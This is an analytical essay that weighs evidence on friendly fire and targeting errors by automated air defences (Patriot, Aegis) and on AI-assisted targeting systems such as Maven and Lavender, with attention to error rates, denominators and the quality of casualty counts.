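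The Army and other defenders of Patriot replied that news cameras were too slow to distinguish a hit from a near miss. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and two missiles closing at 3 kilometres a second get 100 metres closer between frames. This is a fair objection to measurements of close passes, but it doesn't explain Scuds that flew past the explosion and blew up on the ground. The Army also relied on evidence that Postol did not have, including radar data and inspections of damage.

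The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the Army's evidence in September 1992. The Army had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead in only about 25% of engagements. The GAO found the strongest kind of evidence, such as Scud debris or radar data showing a disabled warhead, in about 9% of engagements. In the other high-confidence cases, the data showed that a Patriot had come close, but not that it had destroyed anything.

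The auditors concluded that nobody could say how well Patriot had done against the Scuds, because the Army had lacked the high-speed cameras and other instruments it uses on a test range. They did not conclude that Patriot had stopped only 9% of them. The strongest evidence leaves the success rate somewhere between about 9% and the Army's own estimate, a range too wide to support the original claim.

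A success rate for engaged missiles also leaves out the missiles Patriot never engaged. On February 25, 1991, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to fire at it. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and its binary version of one tenth was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the resulting error was 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. The Army had warned crews about "very long" running times but had not told them how long that was.

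### Automatic fire

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot missile system in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot can't fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

The Army adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where mistaken identity is far more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it officially advised crews not to use automatic mode.

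That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft during the war. But the Army was pleased with Patriot's apparent success against Scuds and came to rely on automatic mode, so weak evidence of that success affected how crews used the system in the next war.

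### Three incidents in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

On the night of March 22, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent.

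The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Patriot could also have checked a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes into this battery. The codes would have helped only if the Tornado's IFF could still answer in that mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. British investigators thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

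The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them, got no IFF reply, and fired. According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how designers had treated Patriot's operators, says they had less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points.

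The British summary calls the battery "autonomous" because it had no link to headquarters. It does not name the firing mode, and it attributes the launch to the crew. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules. The British investigators criticised the rules and the training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed, and Patriot would probably have reclassified it.

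Two days later, an American F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar in Iraq, damaging it but hurting nobody. The Defense Science Board says the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Press reports at the time said that the radar had locked on to the aircraft. IFF could not have corrected the pilot's mistake, because it identifies aircraft, not ground radars. The Board's public summary does not say what mode the battery was operating in or how long the pilot had to decide.

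The blame for the F-16 incident is unclear. The Board lists it as an aircraft firing on a Patriot battery. But CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* called the next shootdown the third known time a Patriot had failed to distinguish friend from enemy, apparently counting the F-16 incident as the battery's failure.

The next shootdown came on April 2, when a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18 near Karbala. In his last email home, White had named American Patriots as one of his main worries, according to UPI (2003).

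After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. Patriot could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. When a ballistic missile track appeared on April 2, the officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The order lifted the safeguard added after the Tornado accident, and the first available launcher fired, causing a second accident.

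Accounts of the false track differ. In 2007, Hawley wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, as did the Defense Science Board. In 2017, he blamed interference between radars for creating a track where there was no missile. In this account, the Patriot missile flew towards the false target, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 nearby. If that is right, a perfect IFF would not have cleared the track, because there was no aircraft at that position to reply.

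NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two missile batteries misidentified a Navy jet and that soldiers violated launch procedures, but that the inquiry's public summary explains neither finding. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release the results. An Army board recommended reprimanding an officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers that unfair and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

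The Air Force then withdrew Patriot's authority to fire, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. No Patriot fired again during the invasion.

### Eighteen per cent and a "substantial success"

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, and two were fratricides, meaning attacks on their own or allied forces. In the Army study, Hawley reports a fratricide rate of 18% and calls it unacceptable. This rate excludes the F-16 incident because the Patriot did not fire. With 11 engagements, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2% to 52%.

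The Defense Science Board nonetheless judged Patriot's missile defence to be a "substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the Board considered the ninth probable. This is much better evidence than the Army had in 1991, although these missiles were easier targets in one respect, because they did not break up in flight as the Scuds had.

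The two verdicts are compatible. In the terms used for medical tests, Patriot's sensitivity to ballistic missiles was close to 100%, while the positive predictive value of its engagements was 82% (9 of 11). The second figure depends heavily on the number of enemy missiles, as the calculation with 41,000 sorties showed. Neither figure shows what human crews would have achieved with less automation. They might have spared both aircraft or been too slow for some of the missiles.

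The Defense Science Board identified three main problems. The encrypted form of IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share enough information. And a largely automatic way of operating was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. Only the last is specific to automation, since bad IFF and missing information would also have hampered a manually controlled battery.

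### Supervising what operators rarely practise

Hawley attributes the accidents to the effect of automation on the people who oversee it. When a machine handles routine engagements, its operators get less practice at identifying targets and lose their feel for what is normal. But they still have to step in when the machine is wrong, and those are the most unusual and difficult cases.

Watching a reliable machine is also difficult. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army study, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After long periods without errors, operators also come to believe that checking is unnecessary. Hawley concludes that a supervised system with a badly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system", even if the rules require human control.

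The 2003 war appears to have given Patriot crews little practice in dealing with the system's errors. About 60 batteries operated for 30 days, or 1,800 battery-days, with two wrongful shootings, so a crew would have needed about 900 days of war, on average, to experience one. Crews may have encountered harmless misclassifications more often, but their training did little to prepare them for these. An Army board of inquiry criticised Patriot training as "rote drills", and the Army often gave key positions to inexperienced soldiers.

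The strongest support for Hawley is that the problem was visible before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Designers assumed that operators would compensate, but Hawley found that nobody had tested that assumption. In a 1992 paper, he had warned about this kind of reliance on automation. After the war, an investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot.

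Similar errors occurred in a 2006 test of new software designed to correct the faults of 2003. The Army had also added a coordination centre to give those deciding whether to fire a better view of the airspace, but fratricides were still "all-too-frequent". However, the crews' training had fallen behind schedule, and Hawley points out that poorly prepared crews make it hard to judge the value of new software.

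Hawley's argument also fits the F/A-18 case better than the Tornado case. In the F/A-18 case, the officer lost track of what the machine would do next. The crew that shot down the Tornado were watching dozens of tracks, had little time, and lacked the information that might have cleared the aircraft, so its destruction was not obviously a failure of vigilance. Hawley acknowledges that research like his can predict the kinds of error operators will make but is very weak at predicting how many. It can't show that manual control would have caused fewer accidents.

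Hawley would keep automatic fire, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. He wants crews to train on confusing cases and learn when to trust the system. The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, but in 2017 he wrote that soldiers still did not stay in these jobs long enough to become truly proficient.

### Mistakes by crews and pilots

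On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can guide weapons to them. The system's recordings showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, decided to fire less than four minutes after first regarding the aircraft as a possible threat.

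The USS Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 is the clearest case in which the machine had the right data and people misread it. The US Navy's inquiry attributed much of the error to stress and expectation. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, so the mistake was not inevitable for a human crew.

But the equipment made the mistake easier. The main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out by comparing successive altitudes. An operator had left the IFF equipment listening at the airport after the airliner took off, so the military signal that suggested an F-14 may have come from another aircraft there. Some later analysts also suspect that Aegis had reassigned the airliner's original track number to a distant aircraft that was descending. The recordings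 don't show what a fully automatic system would have done with this information.

In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship fired at a second jet and missed by one or two aircraft lengths. Air Force Times (2025), citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Depending on the measure, the incident counts as one loss, two wrongful engagements or three misidentifications.

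The Gettysburg fired on returning friendly jets after Houthi forces in Yemen had launched drones and missiles at the ships. Its crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, tagged the jets as "unknown" and mistook them for anti-ship missiles. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch with the carrier group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

Equipment faults contributed here too. Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that IFF was not working and the people on duty did not know it. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and an airborne warning aircraft was also having radar problems. The Navy later found related IFF software faults across its surface fleet and spent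 over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

Investigators still held the captain responsible. They concluded that his decision was imprudent given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a press release from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, lists poor joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion, but does not mention the equipment. Someone who read only that summary would attribute the loss entirely to human error.

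It is uncertain what kind of weapon caused one of the worst losses in the Iran war of 2026. On March 1, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean ground-launched missiles. Two days later, the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026).

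If that report is right, a pilot in one fighter shot down three friendly aircraft, more than Patriot did in the whole 2003 invasion. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) described the report as uncorroborated after Iranian pilots said on state television in June that their low-level raid on an American base had confused the Kuwaitis. The pilots had an obvious reason to claim credit, although CENTCOM had also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft at the time of the shootdowns.

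The most recent case is an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. Two days later, the US military gave its first public explanation, a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that the pilot ejected and is in good condition, and that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. The investigation is still open, and "incorrect targeting" could mean that a pilot or a sensor misidentified the F-16, or that a missile aimed at a drone homed in on the F-16 instead.

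### Counting errors when blame is shared

These seven incidents can't be tallied as human errors and machine errors, because the totals depend on which step is treated as the error.

| Incident | Source of the misidentification | Who or what fired | Known equipment problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | Crew | Crew | Display did not show climb or descent |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot software | Crew | Aircraft's IFF, missing codes and data links |
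| Patriot radar, 2003 | Pilot, possibly misled by the radar's lock | Pilot | Not public |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot software or radar interference | Patriot, after an officer's order | Possible radar interference |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | Crew | Crew | IFF, Link 16 and radar |
| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Not settled | Kuwaiti pilot, according to press reports | Not public |
| F-16, 2026 | Not settled | Another US aircraft | Not public |

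A machine misidentified the target in at least two of the seven incidents, but fired without a further human command in only one. Supporters of automation could therefore attribute nearly all of the losses to people, while opponents could point out that defective equipment contributed to most of the cases with a published investigation.

The most important missing figure is how often people stopped a machine from making a mistake. Suppose that Patriot misclassified 20 friendly aircraft in 2003 and crews prevented 18 of the shootings. Crews would then have caught 90% of the errors, and without crews, 20 aircraft would have been shot down instead of two. If Patriot misclassified only two aircraft, crews caught neither error, and removing the crews would have made no difference. Both cases are consistent with the two aircraft that were shot down. This figure is needed to test both Hawley's claim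 that people supervise machines poorly and the opposite claim.

The record of human decisions has the same gap. Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often a correct IFF reply has stopped a nervous crew from firing, or how often pilots have locked on to a friend and then held back. Near misses may leave no public record because they don't attract investigations the way accidents do. Much of what investigators learn also stays secret. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the Navy redacted many of the conclusions about the Gettysburg.

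Published friendly-fire figures are easy to misuse when they have different denominators. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths, or about 24%, mostly in attacks by people on ground vehicles. Patriot's figure of 18% does not show that it is safer than people, because it is a share of engagements rather than deaths. The share of deaths rises when the enemy kills few soldiers, and the share of engagements rises when the enemy fires few missiles.

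One News Page's *‘Incorrect Targeting’ by Another U.S. Aircraft Downed F-16 in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will stop labelling such incidents "friendly fire". If official statements use vaguer terms, researchers will also find it harder to identify and count the cases.

Broken identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment or missing data links contributed to the loss of both the Tornado, which Patriot's software misidentified, and the Super Hornet, which the Gettysburg's crew misidentified. A machine in place of the Gettysburg's crew would have received the same faulty information, and a crew in place of Patriot's software would still have had no IFF reply from the Tornado. To find out whether the machine or the crew would have done better, the armed forces would have to replay recorded radar tracks to both, including the many thousands at which nobody fired.

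## Is machine-assisted targeting more accurate than human targeting?

An air defence crew judges whether something flying towards it is hostile, but forces that plan air strikes and artillery fire have to search for their targets, often in more video and satellite imagery than people can watch, and then work out what or whom they have found. The US military's main tool for this is Maven, which began in 2017 with software for picking out people and vehicles in drone footage. Palantir, an American data company, later built the Maven Smart System, which combines images with radar and intelligence reports. It helps staff choose targets and send them to the units that fire.

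In 2019 US forces used Maven during a raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, reports that the software detected a vehicle human observers had missed and the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

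Maven found a vehicle that people had overlooked, but if the survivor's account is true, this led to an attack on three civilians who would otherwise have driven home. Supporters of such systems often fail to distinguish the claims that machines find objects faster, identify them correctly more often, and reduce harm to civilians, but each claim needs separate evidence.

### Speed

The evidence is strongest for speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University case study, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Troops practised finding possible targets, checking that they were lawful, ranking them and assigning them to units, and eventually fired live rounds at practice targets. With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than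 2,000 that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Even if these numbers are only roughly right, the saving in labour is very large. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war in which the enemy hid and civilians lived among the targets. Probasco relied on interviews and watching one exercise, and measured efficiency, not how often either cell chose the wrong target.

Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about what to strike and what to leave alone. If 20 people split those decisions equally, with one person making each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

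Recent wars also suggest that AI makes targeting faster. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran in February 2026, thanks partly to AI. The total must also have depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available, so it doesn't measure Maven's contribution.

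The Ukrainian news site Hvylya quotes John Cogbill, an American general, as saying that "shortening kill chains is universally good". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. Shortening it is only good for civilians if accuracy improves too. A force that gets 5% of its targets wrong makes five mistakes a day if it strikes 100 targets a day, and 50 if it strikes 1,000.

### Recognising objects

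In the most widely quoted comparison, humans were more accurate than the machine. In February 2024 the journalist Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg that human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. The published figures did not include the number of images, the time allowed or the number of false alarms.

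Those omissions make "60% correct" hard to interpret. Suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks. One system marks 60 of the tanks and nothing else, so its sensitivity is 60% and 40 tanks would escape. Another marks all 100 tanks and also 67 tractors, so its positive predictive value is about 60% and strikes on its targets could kill 67 farmers.

The comparison may also understate the machine's value, because it ignores how much material an analyst and a machine can each cover. Suppose there are 1,000 images with one tank in each, and an analyst has time to look at 100. If the two percentages are sensitivities, the analyst finds 84 tanks, while Maven can process every image and finds 600. Maven would be less accurate per image but still far more useful for searching, provided someone had time to check its false alarms.

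Other figures for Maven vary widely with place and date. In its first trials, on drone video from the Middle East, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after a little over a week, according to a Defense One report reproduced in Deep Blue Horizon (2017). Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts from Manson's book *Project Maven* that special forces in Somalia that winter found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human observer had seen. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

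*Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine in 2022, the models were at first unprepared for snow or tanks. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, and the models then began to find useful targets.

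This is another example of the gap between benchmark and field performance, and it means no single percentage can describe Maven's accuracy. The 60% figure is nearly three years old. Today's models are probably better, but neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published a newer comparison with human analysts. A useful comparison would report results separately for each kind of terrain, weather and target.

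An older failure shows that a machine may also give no warning when conditions have changed. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force system that had learned to recognise a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Whatever the cause, a rule such as "act only above 80% confidence" would not have filtered out the mistakes.

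### Lavender and the 90% figure

Recognising a tank is easier than deciding whether a person is a combatant. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to decide who was a combatant in Gaza. According to six unnamed intelligence officers, Lavender rated people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one point had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected members.

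The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand. The staff judged that Lavender had correctly linked about 90% of them to Hamas, and the army then approved the system for wide use.

If that account is right, 90% is a positive predictive value. The sample was large enough, since 300 names would give a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points, but the reference standard was much weaker. The checkers were intelligence staff, who may have used some of the same information as the machine, so a mistake in a person's file could have caused both to make the same error. One source also said the training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers defined militants as broadly, they would have counted such people as correct identifications.

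The figure also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew their sample, and the officers said that the threshold moved. Suppose that Gaza had a million adults, 40,000 of them militants, and that the system flagged 37,000 people, of whom 33,300 were militants and 3,700 were not. Its false-alarm rate would be 3,700 out of 960,000 non-militants, or about 0.4%. If a lower threshold raised that rate to 1%, the system would wrongly flag 9,600 people. If it found no additional militants, its positive predictive value would drop from 90% to 78%. Finding more militants would make the drop smaller, but measuring by how much would require a new sample.

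The Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm it was a man. Neither side has published the sample or the results, so outsiders can't check the 90% figure, and there is no comparable figure for analysts working without Lavender. Civilian deaths also depend on whether the army strikes a man alone or at home with his family, so one could infer little about them even from a perfect list of militants.

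### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had carried out the strike with two cruise missiles. It counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). As of June, the United States had not formally admitted causing the harm, although it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base (Airwars, 2026).

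The role of AI is less certain, because most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. They told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven recommended it as a target. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike, and the retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision.

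The outdated label had a human origin. Amnesty International found that the building had once been part of the military compound next to it. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, says that satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

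If these reports are accurate, an ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the error, because a tester who used the military's own database as the reference standard would have marked Maven's recommendation as correct. To catch it, the tester would have had to check a sample of targets against fresh images or sources outside the database.

It is also unclear whether people working without Maven would have spared the school. In 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after planners relied on maps and databases that did not show the embassy's current location. People working more slowly don't reliably correct a bad record, but they have more time to look at a photograph. Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

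One disaster cannot establish an error rate. Maven also supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus. Even if the Pentagon published the outcome of every strike, researchers would have almost no strikes without Maven for comparison.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

People who worked on Maven have claimed that better recognition would save civilians. Kraus reports that after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one team member wrote that they would have lived if the military had adopted Maven's algorithms on its drones sooner. This is plausible, since software might spot a child whom a tired analyst misses, but nobody has published a test on the footage. Such a test would also have to include strikes that people got right, because if researchers replayed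 only the disasters, humans would score zero and any machine that avoided even one would look better.

Data from Somalia allow a rougher check. According to Manson, Maven reached an airbase there in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars's records of alleged American strikes, which go back to 2007, to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The third row is derived from the counts in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

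| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and about 19 from more deaths per strike.

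The change in the last row could be due to chance. The earlier rate of one in seven is about 9 of 64 strikes, and the later rate of slightly more than one in five is between 31 and 34 strikes. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear more than one time in ten.

A bigger problem is that the rise in strikes began before Maven could have contributed to it. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and they had needed to show that the person posed a threat to the United States. The Nation's *Death From Above* explains that after the designation they could strike anyone they judged to be a member of the militant group al-Shabaab, with less vetting by other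 agencies. The military declared 35 strikes in Somalia in 2017, more than twice as many as in 2016.

Since the "before" period includes nine months under the looser rules, it would be better to compare only those months with the two years that followed. Even that comparison would not isolate Maven's effect, because the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used the software, and special forces had at first disconnected it, so some of the "after" strikes did not involve AI. Shabibi acknowledges these difficulties and adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes.

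In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept's version of the investigation, Shabibi (2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven caused the additional deaths, although the headline suggests it did. They also don't rule out that Maven made individual strikes safer while the looser rules made them more dangerous.

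Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Such claims could refer to each strike or to a whole campaign. If Maven had halved the number of civilians killed per strike in Somalia while the number of strikes rose from 64 to 153, total civilian deaths would have risen from 25 to about 30. Palantir could then have accurately cited the lower rate per strike, and its critics the higher total.

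### Counting the dead

All these comparisons need a count of civilian deaths, and the available counts differ widely. In late 2025, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* put the number of civilians killed in American actions since 2007 at 91 to 167, while the US military had confirmed five.

Airwars starts from local reports and grades them. Its estimate includes only deaths that the United States has confirmed or that at least two credible sources report, with an American action confirmed or likely nearby. Claims from a single source account for another 89 to 98 deaths, and incidents with contested responsibility account for 53 to 122 more. All alleged deaths, including a few that Airwars discounts, total between 244 and 407.

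Airwars also lists between 3,192 and 4,877 militants as reportedly killed. Depending on which figures a researcher uses, civilians made up between 0.1% and 11% of the dead. A spokesman could therefore cite the lowest figure to call the campaign 99.9% accurate, and a critic could cite the highest to dispute that.

Disagreement about who the dead were explains part of the gap, because the same raid can count as a complete success or a complete failure depending on whose account is used. In August 2017, Somali troops with American advisers raided farms in the village of Bariire. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that Somali officials at first said they had killed eight jihadist fighters, while local elders said the dead were civilians, some of them children. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in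 Somalia* (2019) reports that the Somali government later acknowledged errors after the deaths of ten civilians.

The military has information that outsiders lack, such as intercepted calls, and an armed group has reasons to pass off dead fighters as civilians. But officials reviewing a strike may rely on the same intelligence that led to it. The Intercept (2019) describes a case in which the military classified a dead person as a terrorist without explaining why, although it apparently had not linked that person to al-Shabaab. Suppose 10 of 100 strikes hit the wrong person, and reviewers who consult the original files notice only two of these mistakes. The official accuracy would be 98% instead of 90%. A machine trained on the reviewers' verdicts would learn to repeat the other eight mistakes.

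The counts also depend on how hard people look. Airwars took over the Somalia records from another organisation in 2019, and its nine-month review found much more reported harm than earlier tallies had (Airwars, 2020). If journalists and researchers paid more attention to Somalia after strikes increased, some of the rise in recorded deaths may reflect better reporting. The number of strikes is also uncertain. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis that found 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, only 14 of them "US supported". Airwars attributes 64 to the United States over nearly the same period, probably because it uses a broader definition.

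Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody usually learns whether the target of a cancelled strike was a fighter.

Official casualty figures can improve. In August 2026 the United States accepted that it had killed more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, as Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports. In Somalia, official reporting is getting worse. The United States has carried out at least 104 air strikes there in 2026, but its Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Researchers who want to repeat Shabibi's comparison with current software will therefore have less data.

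### Arkin's argument

The strongest general argument for using machines in war is more about restraint than about recognizing targets. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, and it feels no fear or desire for revenge. It also need not share the human tendency to interpret new information to fit expectations, which Arkin thought had contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner.

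Arkin expected robots to be better than people, though not perfect, and he had evidence that people often fall short. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

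Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check every planned use of force against coded rules and block any that broke them. But the program would apply those rules to information that may be wrong. In Minab, even a governor with a flawless rule against attacking schools would have allowed the strike, because the database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey have long argued that machines can't reliably tell civilians from fighters, especially when fighters wear no uniform. Arkin accepts that the technology was not ready, and has favoured a moratorium while research continues rather than a permanent ban.

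To test Arkin's claim, researchers would need to put soldiers and machines through the same encounters, including ones with fighters who surrender, wounded enemies and farmers who carry rifles. Field exercises with actors would suit this well, because the organisers know who is playing a civilian and can tell which decisions are right. But an exercise cannot reproduce the fear and anger that he blames for many crimes, so soldiers might behave better in it than they do in war. The machine might also do better than it would in combat, where enemies would soon learn to imitate whatever makes it hold fire.

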